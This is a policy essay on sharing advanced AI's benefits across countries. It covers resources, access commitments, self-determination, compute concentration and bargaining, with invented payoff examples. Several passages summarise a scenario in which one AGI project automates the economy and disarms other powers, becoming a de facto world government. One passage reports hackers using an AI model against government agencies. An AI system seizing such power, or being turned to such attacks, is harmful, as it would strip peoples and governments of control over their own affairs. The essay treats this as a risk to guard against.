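# International benefit-sharing for advanced AI: why states might accept it and where it fails when few hold the technology

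## What would be shared, and who holds it now?

International benefit-sharing for advanced AI means deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the money that AI earns. The proposals respond to the concentration of AI development in a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. These companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people elsewhere mostly use them on terms set abroad. The leading states are those that host the companies, at present chiefly the United States and China, and a recipient state is one that would receive benefits or access under an agreement.

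The usual argument for sharing is that it would make poorer countries richer. A less obvious one is that it would leave them freer to run their own affairs. But an agreement can expand what a country is able to do while also giving a foreign company or government the means to take that ability away. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on what the country receives and how many other suppliers it could turn to.

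*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, defines the practice as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". This broad definition covers charity as well as subsidies that a government gives its own exporters to win markets from a rival. It excludes ordinary sales, although users may not notice the difference. In January 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states without any treaty obliging it to. For much of the world, an agreement on access would therefore mainly add a lower price and some assurance that the service will remain available.

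The idea of benefit-sharing is older than advanced AI. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights made a version of it binding on the states that joined. Whether this right also grounds a moral duty between countries is a separate question. An early proposal for AI, the Windfall Clause of 2019, asked companies to pledge part of any enormous future profits. In 2020 the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed an advisory body on AI, which started work in October 2023. Earlier that year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them, with the vaccine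 alliance Gavi and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as precedents. The UN body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), asked for a network of centres that would supply computing power, training data and expertise, but called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get. A conference paper, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* (2024), then sorted the proposals into the three forms that Dennis and colleagues adopted.

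### Three forms of sharing

The first form is sharing development resources: computing power ("compute"), skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. Dennis and colleagues cite, among other examples, an innovation lab in Nairobi, Kenya, to support local developers. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced the lab as part of a $1 billion digital programme.

How much control the giver keeps varies a lot within this form. Nobody can take back training that an engineer has already had, though the engineer may leave the country; reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A published dataset is equally hard to take back. Chips that have arrived in the country stay there, but the next generation has to come from the same few suppliers. The giver keeps the most control over rented cloud computing, because a provider can grant, adjust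 or withdraw access as needed. Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for a donor managing a budget, but a recipient that worries about being cut off would see it as a drawback.

Each input to AI is also of little use without the others. A country can do little with chips, for example, if it lacks engineers or reliable electricity. A donor that shares one input and withholds the rest therefore gives up less control than the size of the gift suggests.

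The second form is access to finished systems. A user can reach a model through an application such as a chatbot, or through an API, an interface that lets the user's software send requests to a model on the company's own machines. A user can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. States can support access. For example, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million of financing between January 2020 and September 2023 to help low- and middle-income countries buy American AI technology. That sum is tiny compared with the Kenyan programme, and even smaller compared with the cost of building frontier models.

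A provider that shares AI through an application or an API keeps the model, sets the price and the rules of use, and can refuse service. Publishing the weights gives up this control. People in over 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all, and Meta has no practical way to recall those copies. It can decide only whether to publish its next model. Security analysts worry about this because a dangerous capability would be just as hard to recall. A cautious leading state therefore has the most reason to withhold the weights, even though they would give recipients the most independence.

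The third form is sharing the financial proceeds. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would commit in advance to donate a portion of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The giver keeps all of the technology, and keeps the money until it pays. Past behaviour is not encouraging. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it reportedly planned to abandon that model to attract investors. Among governments, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid in 2023.

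Money has the advantage that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, such as clinics or power lines. But in a short summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis concede that cash may not address concerns about self-determination. One reason is that cash buys AI only from someone willing to sell it, so a country with a large AI dividend could still find that no supplier will serve it.

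### What an access commitment has to specify

An access commitment is a promise that named states or their residents may use certain AI systems on stated terms. Vague commitments are easy to make. Suppose, to use an invented example, that a leading state promises country R "affordable access to advanced AI". It could keep that promise by offering a two-year-old chatbot. A more specific promise would let anyone resident in R, including public bodies, use by API every model that the leading state's companies sell to the public at home. Each model would be available within 30 days of its home release, at half the home price. The commitment would last ten years, and only a joint panel could suspend the service. R could then check whether each term was met and complain if one wasn't.

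The hardest part to write down is which models would be shared. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a treaty that lists models by name will soon cover only models anybody can get. A formula tied to what the companies sell at home would stay current longer, but it would miss their best systems if they keep those for internal use. The treaty also has to specify the level of access, because developers may restrict what outsiders can do with a model to stop them from imitating it.

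The definition of users also matters, because a promise to "the state" might reach only ministries, and a promise to "residents" might exclude the army or a state-owned bank. Price matters more than readers in rich countries may expect. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, and Dennis and colleagues put a year's subscription at no less than 20% of average annual income per head in low-income countries. A low price helps little if the number of requests is tightly limited, so the clause on price should also cover volume.

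A longer promise gives a recipient more reason to build hospitals or tax offices around the system, but also more to lose if the conditions turn out badly. Some conditions are about safety, such as joining an international standard, while others would bind the recipient commercially. Dennis and colleagues mention two that could undermine a country's capacity to develop its own technology: a restriction on building competing models and a requirement to use only the provider's cloud.

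The last question is who may suspend access. The state that signs the agreement usually does not own the model, and the company that owns the model often does not own the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A request from country R may therefore depend on a developer, a cloud company and a government. A promise from one of them leaves the other two free to suspend access unless the agreement binds them as well.

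### Self-determination in law and in technology

Self-determination means that a people decides its own political, economic and social course. Article 1(2) of the UN Charter (1945) makes respect for "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" a basis for friendly relations among nations. The two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, turn this principle into a right. Under their identical Article 1, all peoples have the right to freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. The United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second, so both have accepted the article, though through different treaties.

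The article protects a people's freedom to choose and its right to dispose of its own natural wealth and resources. It does not include a right to technology that somebody else has made. A government that wants access to frontier models can argue that its people cannot freely pursue their economic development without that access, but this is an argument about the modern economy that the text does not settle.

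Dennis and colleagues use a narrower notion, technological self-determination, which they define as a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology by its own values, without undue outside control. A country can have more or less of this capacity, whereas self-determination in the covenants is a right that a people holds however poor it is. A country can also gain in one part of the capacity while losing in another. If it buys good AI services on fair terms, but the contract forbids it to train a rival model, it becomes more able to adopt AI and less able to develop it. It may also have to regulate systems that foreigners built and that it cannot inspect. Whether such a bargain counts as progress depends on whether the country cares most about developing, adopting or regulating technology.

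The definition also depends on what counts as "undue" influence, but it gives no test for deciding. Every trading country accepts some outside influence over its technology. A safety rule that binds both giver and recipient looks easier to accept than a demand for the recipient's votes at the United Nations, though both are influence.

The legal right belongs to peoples, but governments sign the agreements, and a government's interests can diverge from its people's. A government may want AI for surveillance that its citizens would refuse if asked. It may prefer a contract that pays out before the next election to one that trains engineers over fifteen years. Sharing money presents the same difficulty. Dennis and colleagues note that payments through local governments raise concerns about transparency and political interference, while payments directly to individuals let outsiders decide how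 to allocate resources in another country.

Giving a country access can also leave out most of its people. A study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47% of urban residents in Sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. The Māori data sovereignty movement in New Zealand and the First Nations principles on data ownership in Canada claim control over technology for peoples within a country, and a treaty between governments could easily ignore those claims. A sharing agreement can therefore strengthen a state without advancing the self-determination of the people, or peoples, who live there.

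### Who holds the technology

*Geopolitics of AI*, a continually updated page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has the newest count by country, dated 27 October 2026. It reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI's older comparison of large groups of linked AI chips, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of total performance and China 15%, so both methods of counting show an American lead.

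Computing power looks even more concentrated when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25% and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. Ownership differs from location, since an American company may put its chips in Singapore or Johannesburg.

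The Chinese figure also omits smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, had reached China illegally through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8%, still well below Google's.

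The frontier developers themselves use a smaller slice than one might guess. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Developer | Computing power used | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
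| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that comes to about 6.1 million, or some 30% of the world total. Much of the remainder runs recommendation systems and advertising, or serves other cloud customers. All five developers are American. Chinese companies also train advanced models. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The database covers only a selection of models and tracks the computing power used to train them rather than how well they work, so it is little help in judging whether a cheaper model from a third country would be good enough for a tax office.

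Income is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. For now, any scheme to share proceeds would draw mainly on American companies and would need their consent or the American government's.

Even the leading states depend on others for chip-making. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, credits Nvidia with over 60% of total AI computing power, and Google and Amazon with much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, though an expansion of its production in the United States began operating in 2025. The Dutch firm ASML is similarly dominant in the lithography machines used to make these chips. China's alternative is still small. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce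 less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. If technological self-determination required complete self-sufficiency, even the United States would not have it.

Between 32 and 34 countries host AI data centres, depending on which version of a University of Oxford study is cited. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites 32. ITPro's news report on the study, *So much for data sovereignty*, gives 33, of which 24 have hardware suited to training models and nine can only run them. The consultancy Deloitte quotes 34. The study covers public cloud services, so it would miss a government's private cluster. Even so, about 160 countries appear to have no public AI computing within their borders. World Bank figures show that ordinary data centres that rent out space are also concentrated in richer countries. In June 2025 high-income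 countries had 77% of capacity and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

A country can host AI data centres without controlling them. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU. South Africa, the only African country in the Oxford count, has four AI data centres, all of them foreign-owned, as the regional news site iAfrica reports. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them. The host country gets jobs, tax revenue and perhaps faster service, and it can send inspectors. But the foreign operator may still be able to switch off the service at will, and philosophers who write about domination would object to that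 power even if the operator never used it.

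## Why might a state accept a sharing agreement to protect its self-determination?

A government that dislikes depending on foreign operators could refuse to sign any agreement with the states that host them. Refusing would not free it from foreign AI, though. It would still have to buy from the same few companies, build something of its own or go without, and each of these could leave it less able to run the country than an agreement would. The argument for accepting has four premises:

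1. A people can govern itself only if its state has enough economic and security capacity to carry out what it decides.
2. Advanced AI may come to determine how much of that capacity a state has.
3. Most states cannot build advanced AI alone.
4. An agreement that secures access to AI and limits the leading state's power can leave such a state more self-governing than its fallback, which is what it can expect if it makes no agreement.

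If all four premises are true, a state can have reason to accept a sharing agreement to protect its self-determination, even though it gives up some freedom by signing. Many actual agreements could still be bad bargains, and the comparison is with what the state would have without an agreement, which may be poor, rather than with full independence. Dennis and colleagues base their concern about technological self-determination on something close to premises 2 and 3. The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish.

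### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is about being able to use the right to self-determination, rather than just having it. A parliament can vote for universal vaccination, but the vote changes little if the health ministry cannot buy vaccines or find the children who missed them. It is harder to say how much capacity is enough. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still governs itself, so self-government evidently does not require military strength. But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a study of what AI means for low- and middle-income countries, describes a 2022 ransomware attack that hit several Costa Rican ministries and forced the government to declare a national emergency. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security response teams, while only six low-income countries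 have a team in the leading international forum.

A state plausibly needs some minimum of AI capacity to govern itself, but more capacity does not always bring more self-government. According to the World Bank, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance tools, such as facial recognition, after political unrest, and these tools strengthen the government rather than its people.

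Premise 2 depends on how AI develops, because what governments have got from it so far is useful but not decisive. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped to reduce a large backlog. Brazil's supreme court has a system that reads scanned documents and cuts the time needed to check whether an appeal is eligible from 40 minutes to five seconds. A country without either tool could still run its courts. Evidence of benefits is also thin. A review for the World Bank covered 9,762 studies of AI in digital health and found only 17 with causal evidence that a tool for frontline health workers in poorly resourced settings improved care, health or efficiency. Economists cited by Dennis and colleagues disagree about what comes next. Some expect a modest effect on growth, and others want governments to plan for automation that transforms economies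 within a decade.

Security is a stronger reason for a state to accept a sharing agreement. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. A later Anthropic model, Mythos, reportedly found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major web browser tested, and Anthropic restricted its release. A ministry without access to such tools may soon have to defend itself against attackers who have them.

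In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what would happen if one project built artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, which then rapidly produced much more capable systems. They think the project might automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed, which would in effect make it a world government. The scenario depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress continues and how few actors control it. They call the note work in progress and hold its policy implications weakly.

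The two possibilities call for different agreements. If AI resembles electricity, a country mostly needs affordable access and time to reorganise its firms and ministries. If AI develops as MacAskill and Hadshar fear, cheap access to a chatbot would not protect the country, and the clauses that limit the leading state's power would matter most. A government should take the second possibility seriously even if it seems unlikely, because it would have so much to lose. It should therefore check whether an agreement prepares it only for the first.

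Premise 3 looks secure at the frontier. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. That sum covers entire cloud businesses, so it overstates the cost of one model. Colossus, the world's most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025, is a better guide. Its hardware cost its owner, xAI, over $7 billion. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers was growing by a factor of 1.9 a year. At that rate, a successor a year later would cost more than $13 billion. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and leaves little room for costly industrial policy.

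The premise that a state cannot build AI alone is weaker for models below the frontier. The United Arab Emirates and the Indian company Sarvam AI have both trained models from scratch, the former's being the Falcon series, and Sub-Saharan Africa has InkubaLM, a model for African languages. None of these models makes its home country a leading state, but a tax office, for example, may not need a frontier model. Countries could also pool their efforts without a leading state, although they would still have to buy its chips. The World Bank recommends combining open models with regional computing centres shared by several countries.

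Premise 4 compares two imperfect options, going without an agreement and accepting one. Without an agreement, a country may be able to buy good AI services for years, but nothing obliges the leading state to keep allowing the sales or to refrain from using its advantage against the buyer. Under an agreement, the leading state promises to do both. The premise holds only if that promise is credible and the agreement protects more self-government than its obligations take away.

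The leading state partly controls the fallback, which complicates this comparison. Since 2018 the United States has introduced controls that require government approval for exports of advanced chips to restricted buyers. Suppose a leading state tightened such controls on country R and then offered to relax them in return for a treaty. R would have reason to sign, because the treaty is better than its new fallback, but it would be worse off than before the controls were tightened. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states may use AI to extract concessions, as other countries do with oil or financial infrastructure. A fairer test is whether R would also prefer the agreement to its situation before the leading state applied any pressure.

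### A rival that may lose the race

Premise 3 may not apply to a state strong enough to compete, such as China, because it has some chance of building the most advanced AI itself. But such a state also has more to fear from coming second, since the winner could gain overwhelming military and economic superiority over it. It might therefore prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits, with security assurances, to a gamble on winning.

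In a hypothetical race, a rival has a 30% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so racing is worth 30 on average. The leader offers it a share worth 40 to stop. If a broken promise would leave the rival with nothing, it does better by accepting if it thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to keep the promise. It might accept at lower odds if it fears defeat more than it desires victory.

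The rival's choice also depends on what the leader shares. If the leader hands over technology that raises the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 45%, racing becomes worth 45 and an offer of 40 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues describe this problem, citing models of AI competition in which sharing narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They suggest that agreements may need to include monitoring of how the parties develop AI. Sharing money or finished services may carry less risk of prompting a race, though money can also buy chips.

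MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the leader has reason to care about its rival's fears, because a state that expects another to become a world government might steal the model's weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch strikes to prevent it. They therefore want countries outside the leading project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. But they would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. China would then receive benefits and promises but few or no votes, and a government concerned about self-determination is unlikely to ignore that.

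Dennis and colleagues imagine the United States offering conditional benefits to competitors after it has gained an extremely dominant position, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. A competitor would want these assurances earlier, while it can still bargain. MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries might obtain access to the leading model by threatening war or by withholding components needed to make chips. Few recipient states could make either threat, so most would have much less to bargain with.

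### Three options compared

A smaller state has no realistic hope of winning the race to build advanced AI. Its options are to build alone, buy on the market or join an agreement. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the choice. They score how well each option would leave the country able to run its own affairs over, say, ten years. The country loses its market supply with probability *p*, and the leading state keeps its promise with probability *q*.

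| Option | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 100 (10% chance) | 10 (90% chance) | 20 | −1 |
| Buy on the market | 60 | 15, if cut off (*p*) | 0 | 60 − 45*p* |
| Join an agreement | 65, if the promise is kept (*q*) | 15 | 5, for restrictions | 10 + 50*q* |

Building alone is by far the worst option, with a value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 − 20, or −1. Even if the country were certain to lose its market supply, buying would be worth 15, and building would need about a 28% chance of success to match that. A government may still build for pride or to train its engineers, but in this example protection against a cut-off doesn't justify the project.

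Whether buying or joining is better for a state depends on *p*, the probability that it loses its market supply, and *q*, the probability that the sharing promise holds. At *p* = 0.4, buying is worth 42 and joining is worth 10 + 50*q*, so joining is better if *q* is above 0.64. More generally, joining is better if *q* exceeds 1 − 0.9*p*. A country with a 10% risk of losing its market supply would need to be more than 91% confident in the promise, while one with a 60% risk would need to be more than 46% confident.

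If the promise is as likely to fail as market supply, so that *q* = 1 − *p*, joining is worth 60 − 50*p*. That is less than the market's 60 − 45*p* unless there is no risk at all, in which case the two are equal. A kept promise is worth 65, but the restrictions reduce this to 60, the same as uninterrupted market supply. If the leading state breaks its promise, the country has 15, which the restrictions reduce to 10. In this example, then, a state that joins accepts restrictions in exchange for greater reliability, and it should refuse an agreement that is no more reliable than an ordinary contract.

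The treaty would be more attractive to the country if the restrictions lapsed as soon as the leading state broke its promise. A broken promise would then leave the country with 15, the same as a market cut-off, and joining would be the better choice whenever *q* exceeds 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.4, the minimum *q* falls from 0.64 to 0.60. The improvement is small because the restrictions do the country little harm in this example. The right to drop them would be worth much more if they stopped the country from training its own engineers.

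Averages can also mislead a government that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome, because buying never leaves it below 15, while joining under the original terms can leave it at 10. The example also assumes that a cut-off does the same damage whether a country buys or joins, although a country that had relied on a treaty for years might have more to lose.

### Would markets spread AI anyway?

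A sceptic may doubt that *p* is close to 0.4. Companies want customers, and they have spread AI quickly without a treaty. The World Bank estimates that poorer countries took about 80 years to widely adopt the steam engine, 40 to adopt electricity and 20 to adopt computers and the internet. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

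By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap across whole populations must be wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online.

These figures support the case for a treaty less strongly than one might expect. OpenAI already offered its service almost everywhere, so refusal to supply is mostly not the cause of the low numbers. Firms in the developing countries that the World Bank surveyed gave lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons for not using AI. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68% lacked consistent internet access. A commitment to share access to AI would not provide either. Money for infrastructure might, but a country could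 seek that as ordinary development aid.

Prices have fallen too. In late 2022, it cost about $20 to process a million tokens (the word fragments that language models handle) with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT. Two years later it cost $0.07, so a ministry that was happy with the 2022 model could have had the same quality for almost nothing.

Based on these trends, the World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and only later, if at all, try to advance the frontier. Adapting often means adding local languages, laws and data to an open model, as the makers of Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia have done. The bank considers full "AI sovereignty" too expensive for most countries and recommends that they use several suppliers, with contracts that let them move their data elsewhere. Indermit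 Gill, its chief economist, said at the launch that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

Following this advice would weaken the case for joining. In the invented example, suppose the country uses two suppliers, each with a 40% chance of cutting it off, and can switch between them at no cost. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 16%. Buying on the market is then worth 52.8, and joining is better only if the probability that the promise holds is above about 0.86. A government that can arrange this has little need for a treaty to secure its supply.

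But the risks may not be independent. Two American companies could both be bound by the same order from Washington, and both might run on the same company's cloud. In that case the chance of losing both stays close to 40%, and the second contract adds little protection. Pairing an American supplier with a Chinese one would help more, but the World Bank warns that mixing technologies from different countries can make systems work badly together and expose the buyer to conflicting regulations. Open-weight models that the country has already downloaded would also reduce the harm from a cut-off, though they lag behind the best closed models.

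Falling prices also don't guarantee access to the newest capability. The drop from $20 to $0.07 is for a fixed level of performance, and the World Bank says it does not apply to the latest frontier model. This matters little for translating a form, but in cyber-defence an older model may miss vulnerabilities that an attacker with a newer one finds. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a government outside the chosen group could not get access by paying more. A treaty might have guaranteed it access, but might equally have contained an exception for dangerous models.

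A state that relies on the market also has no guarantee that today's terms will last. The World Bank cautions that the conditions that now favour developing countries may not persist. More than half of the foundation models released between 2018 and 2024 had some form of open licence, but the open share of models that researchers class as notable has been falling since 2020. Companies may stop publishing models, and governments may restrict exports. After the American cut-off of foreign access in June 2026, recipients can no longer treat such restrictions as a remote possibility.

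The largest gap in the market's protection is that a contract for AI services doesn't limit what the leading state may do with its own AI. Changing suppliers wouldn't stop a superpower from using AI to disable a country's networks or outmatch its army. The World Bank deliberately leaves aside whether and when AI might match human thinking at almost any task, and asks how countries can use the technology to improve people's lives. Its advice is sensible for a health ministry deciding what to buy next year, but it doesn't address the concerns of a defence ministry worried about the scenario MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

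The objection that states can buy AI on the market holds against agreements that offer little more than ordinary access. A country with good electricity, several independent suppliers and modest needs can do without such an agreement. To appeal to that country, an agreement has to offer something it cannot buy, such as a guaranteed place in the queue for new models or a restraint on the leading state.

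### What joining could cost in self-government

The same concern for self-determination can also lead a state to refuse. The loss from restrictions is only 5 in the example above, but it would be much larger under some proposals.

A sharing agreement could also limit a state's self-determination, for example by requiring inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people. The proposal is mainly about preventing danger rather than sharing benefits, but a benefit-sharing agreement could easily come with similar duties. The United States and China would lead a coalition, gather information on whether anyone was advancing AI capabilities, and each verify compliance independently. They would also be the first members of the agreement's governing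 council, which might later admit other powerful states. A member state outside the council would open its data centres to inspection under rules that two foreign governments control.

Inspections need not be humiliating. If they apply equally to everyone, a small country can also learn from them whether the leading states are keeping their word, which it could hardly find out by itself. How much inspections limit self-government depends on who inspects, what the inspectors may see and whether the country can inspect in return. Counting chips at a commercial data centre is a limited intrusion, but access to an intelligence service's records is a much greater one, which many governments would refuse whatever they were offered.

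Limits on domestic development are a second drawback, and they affect some countries more than others. A country with no AI industry loses little now by promising not to train frontier models, but it gives up the option to do so later, which it may regret if training becomes cheaper. The United Arab Emirates, which has an AI industry, would lose more immediately. A ban that also covered adapting existing models would hurt almost every country. The World Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries their biggest gains. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned foreign medical norms. A health ministry that used such a tool and could not modify it would be adopting another country's medical policy.

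Climate policy offers a precedent for this problem. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, many projects that transferred green technology to poorer countries came with restrictive intellectual property clauses. Dennis and colleagues report that these clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local conditions or build on it.

Benefits may also come with conditions on policy. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "grand bargain" in which a country receives AI benefits for joining safety agreements and helping to keep dangerous models from spreading. They add that leading states might exchange benefits for diplomatic support on matters unrelated to AI. A safety condition can protect the recipient too, whereas a demand for support in an unrelated trade dispute only lets another state decide the recipient's position.

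A country that stays out doesn't escape such pressure altogether. The World Bank argues that dependence on a powerful partner can shape a country's choices even if the partner never makes a threat. Its example is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. States with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower or never supported it. The pattern doesn't prove that pressure caused the difference, as close partners often hold similar views anyway. But it suggests that a treaty's written conditions should be compared with the unwritten ones a buyer already faces. A parliament can read and debate written conditions, which is an advantage if they replace the informal demands instead of adding to them.

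Signing a sharing agreement can be an act of self-determination if the people or their representatives have a real choice. This justification weakens over time, because a ten-year agreement binds later parliaments that had no part in accepting it. Leaving also becomes harder as schools and ministries come to rely on the shared systems, so a right to withdraw may offer little protection.

In the example, the harm from restrictions can quickly change whether a country should accept the agreement. If that harm is 10 instead of 5, a country with a 40% risk of losing its market supply should accept only if the promise has a probability above 0.74 of holding. At that level of harm, a country whose risk is below about 11% should decline even a perfectly reliable promise. If the harm is 23 or more, the country facing the 40% risk should also decline, however trustworthy the leading state is.

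## Why would the leading states offer one?

A leading state that signs a sharing agreement may have to sell below the market price, export chips that its own companies want, or accept limits on how it uses its own AI. Some of its voters may approve of this generosity, but an agreement that rests on generosity alone could end with the next election. It would be more likely to last if the leading state also gained from it. A government might want other countries to follow safety rules or become allies and customers. It might also hope to calm a race that endangers everyone, or to give a rival less reason to sabotage its AI projects. Most recipient states can help only by following safety rules and becoming customers, because they are too weak to race or to pose much of a threat.

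### Paying for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, for example by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

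The leading state has a reason to offer benefits because a badly controlled AI system could harm it no matter where the system was built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs country R 5 units and reduces a shared risk by an amount worth 1 unit to R and 8 to the leading state. R would lose 4 units by adopting the rule, so it won't do so on its own. If the leading state offers benefits in return that are worth more than 4 units to R and cost less than 8 to provide, both gain. Access to a finished model suits this kind of deal, since serving one more user may cost the provider much less than the access is worth to the user.

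A competing offer can prevent a deal. If another leading state offers R something worth 3 with no safety rule attached, and R can take only one offer, the minimum R will accept rises from 4 to 7. O'Keefe foresees that Chips for Peace may have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. This competition improves R's bargaining position, but it could leave the world with weaker safety rules than either leading state would like.

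How much compensation a country needs also depends on which models the rules would cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest threshold would mostly affect large developers, while the lowest would also cover far smaller models. A government that had paid for its own national model would want more in return for accepting the lower threshold.

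O'Keefe would let recipients choose among benefits including subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity and cash. He also wants recipients to help shape the agreement from the start. But he worries that a country might accept chips or model weights, then abandon the safety rules and keep what it had received. A leading state will therefore prefer benefits it can withdraw. Under Chips for Peace, a country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. A country deciding whether to join would have to weigh its compensation against the power this gives the other members.

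### Sharing the prize of a race

Two states racing to build advanced AI may both take risks that neither wants. In an invented example, two equally matched racers compete for a prize worth 100. Either can cut corners on safety, for instance by shortening its tests, which raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lowers its payoff by 6. If the loser gets nothing, cutting corners adds 10 to a racer's expected winnings, which is more than the 6 it loses. The other racer has the same incentive, and if both cut corners, each still has a 50% chance of winning but is 6 worse off.

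Now suppose they agree beforehand that the winner will keep 70 and the loser will get 30. Winning is then worth only 40 more than losing, so raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points gains a racer only 4. A racer still loses 6 by cutting corners, so neither has a reason to do it, whatever the other does. Any split that gives the winner less than 60 more than the loser has the same effect, so the winner could keep almost 80.

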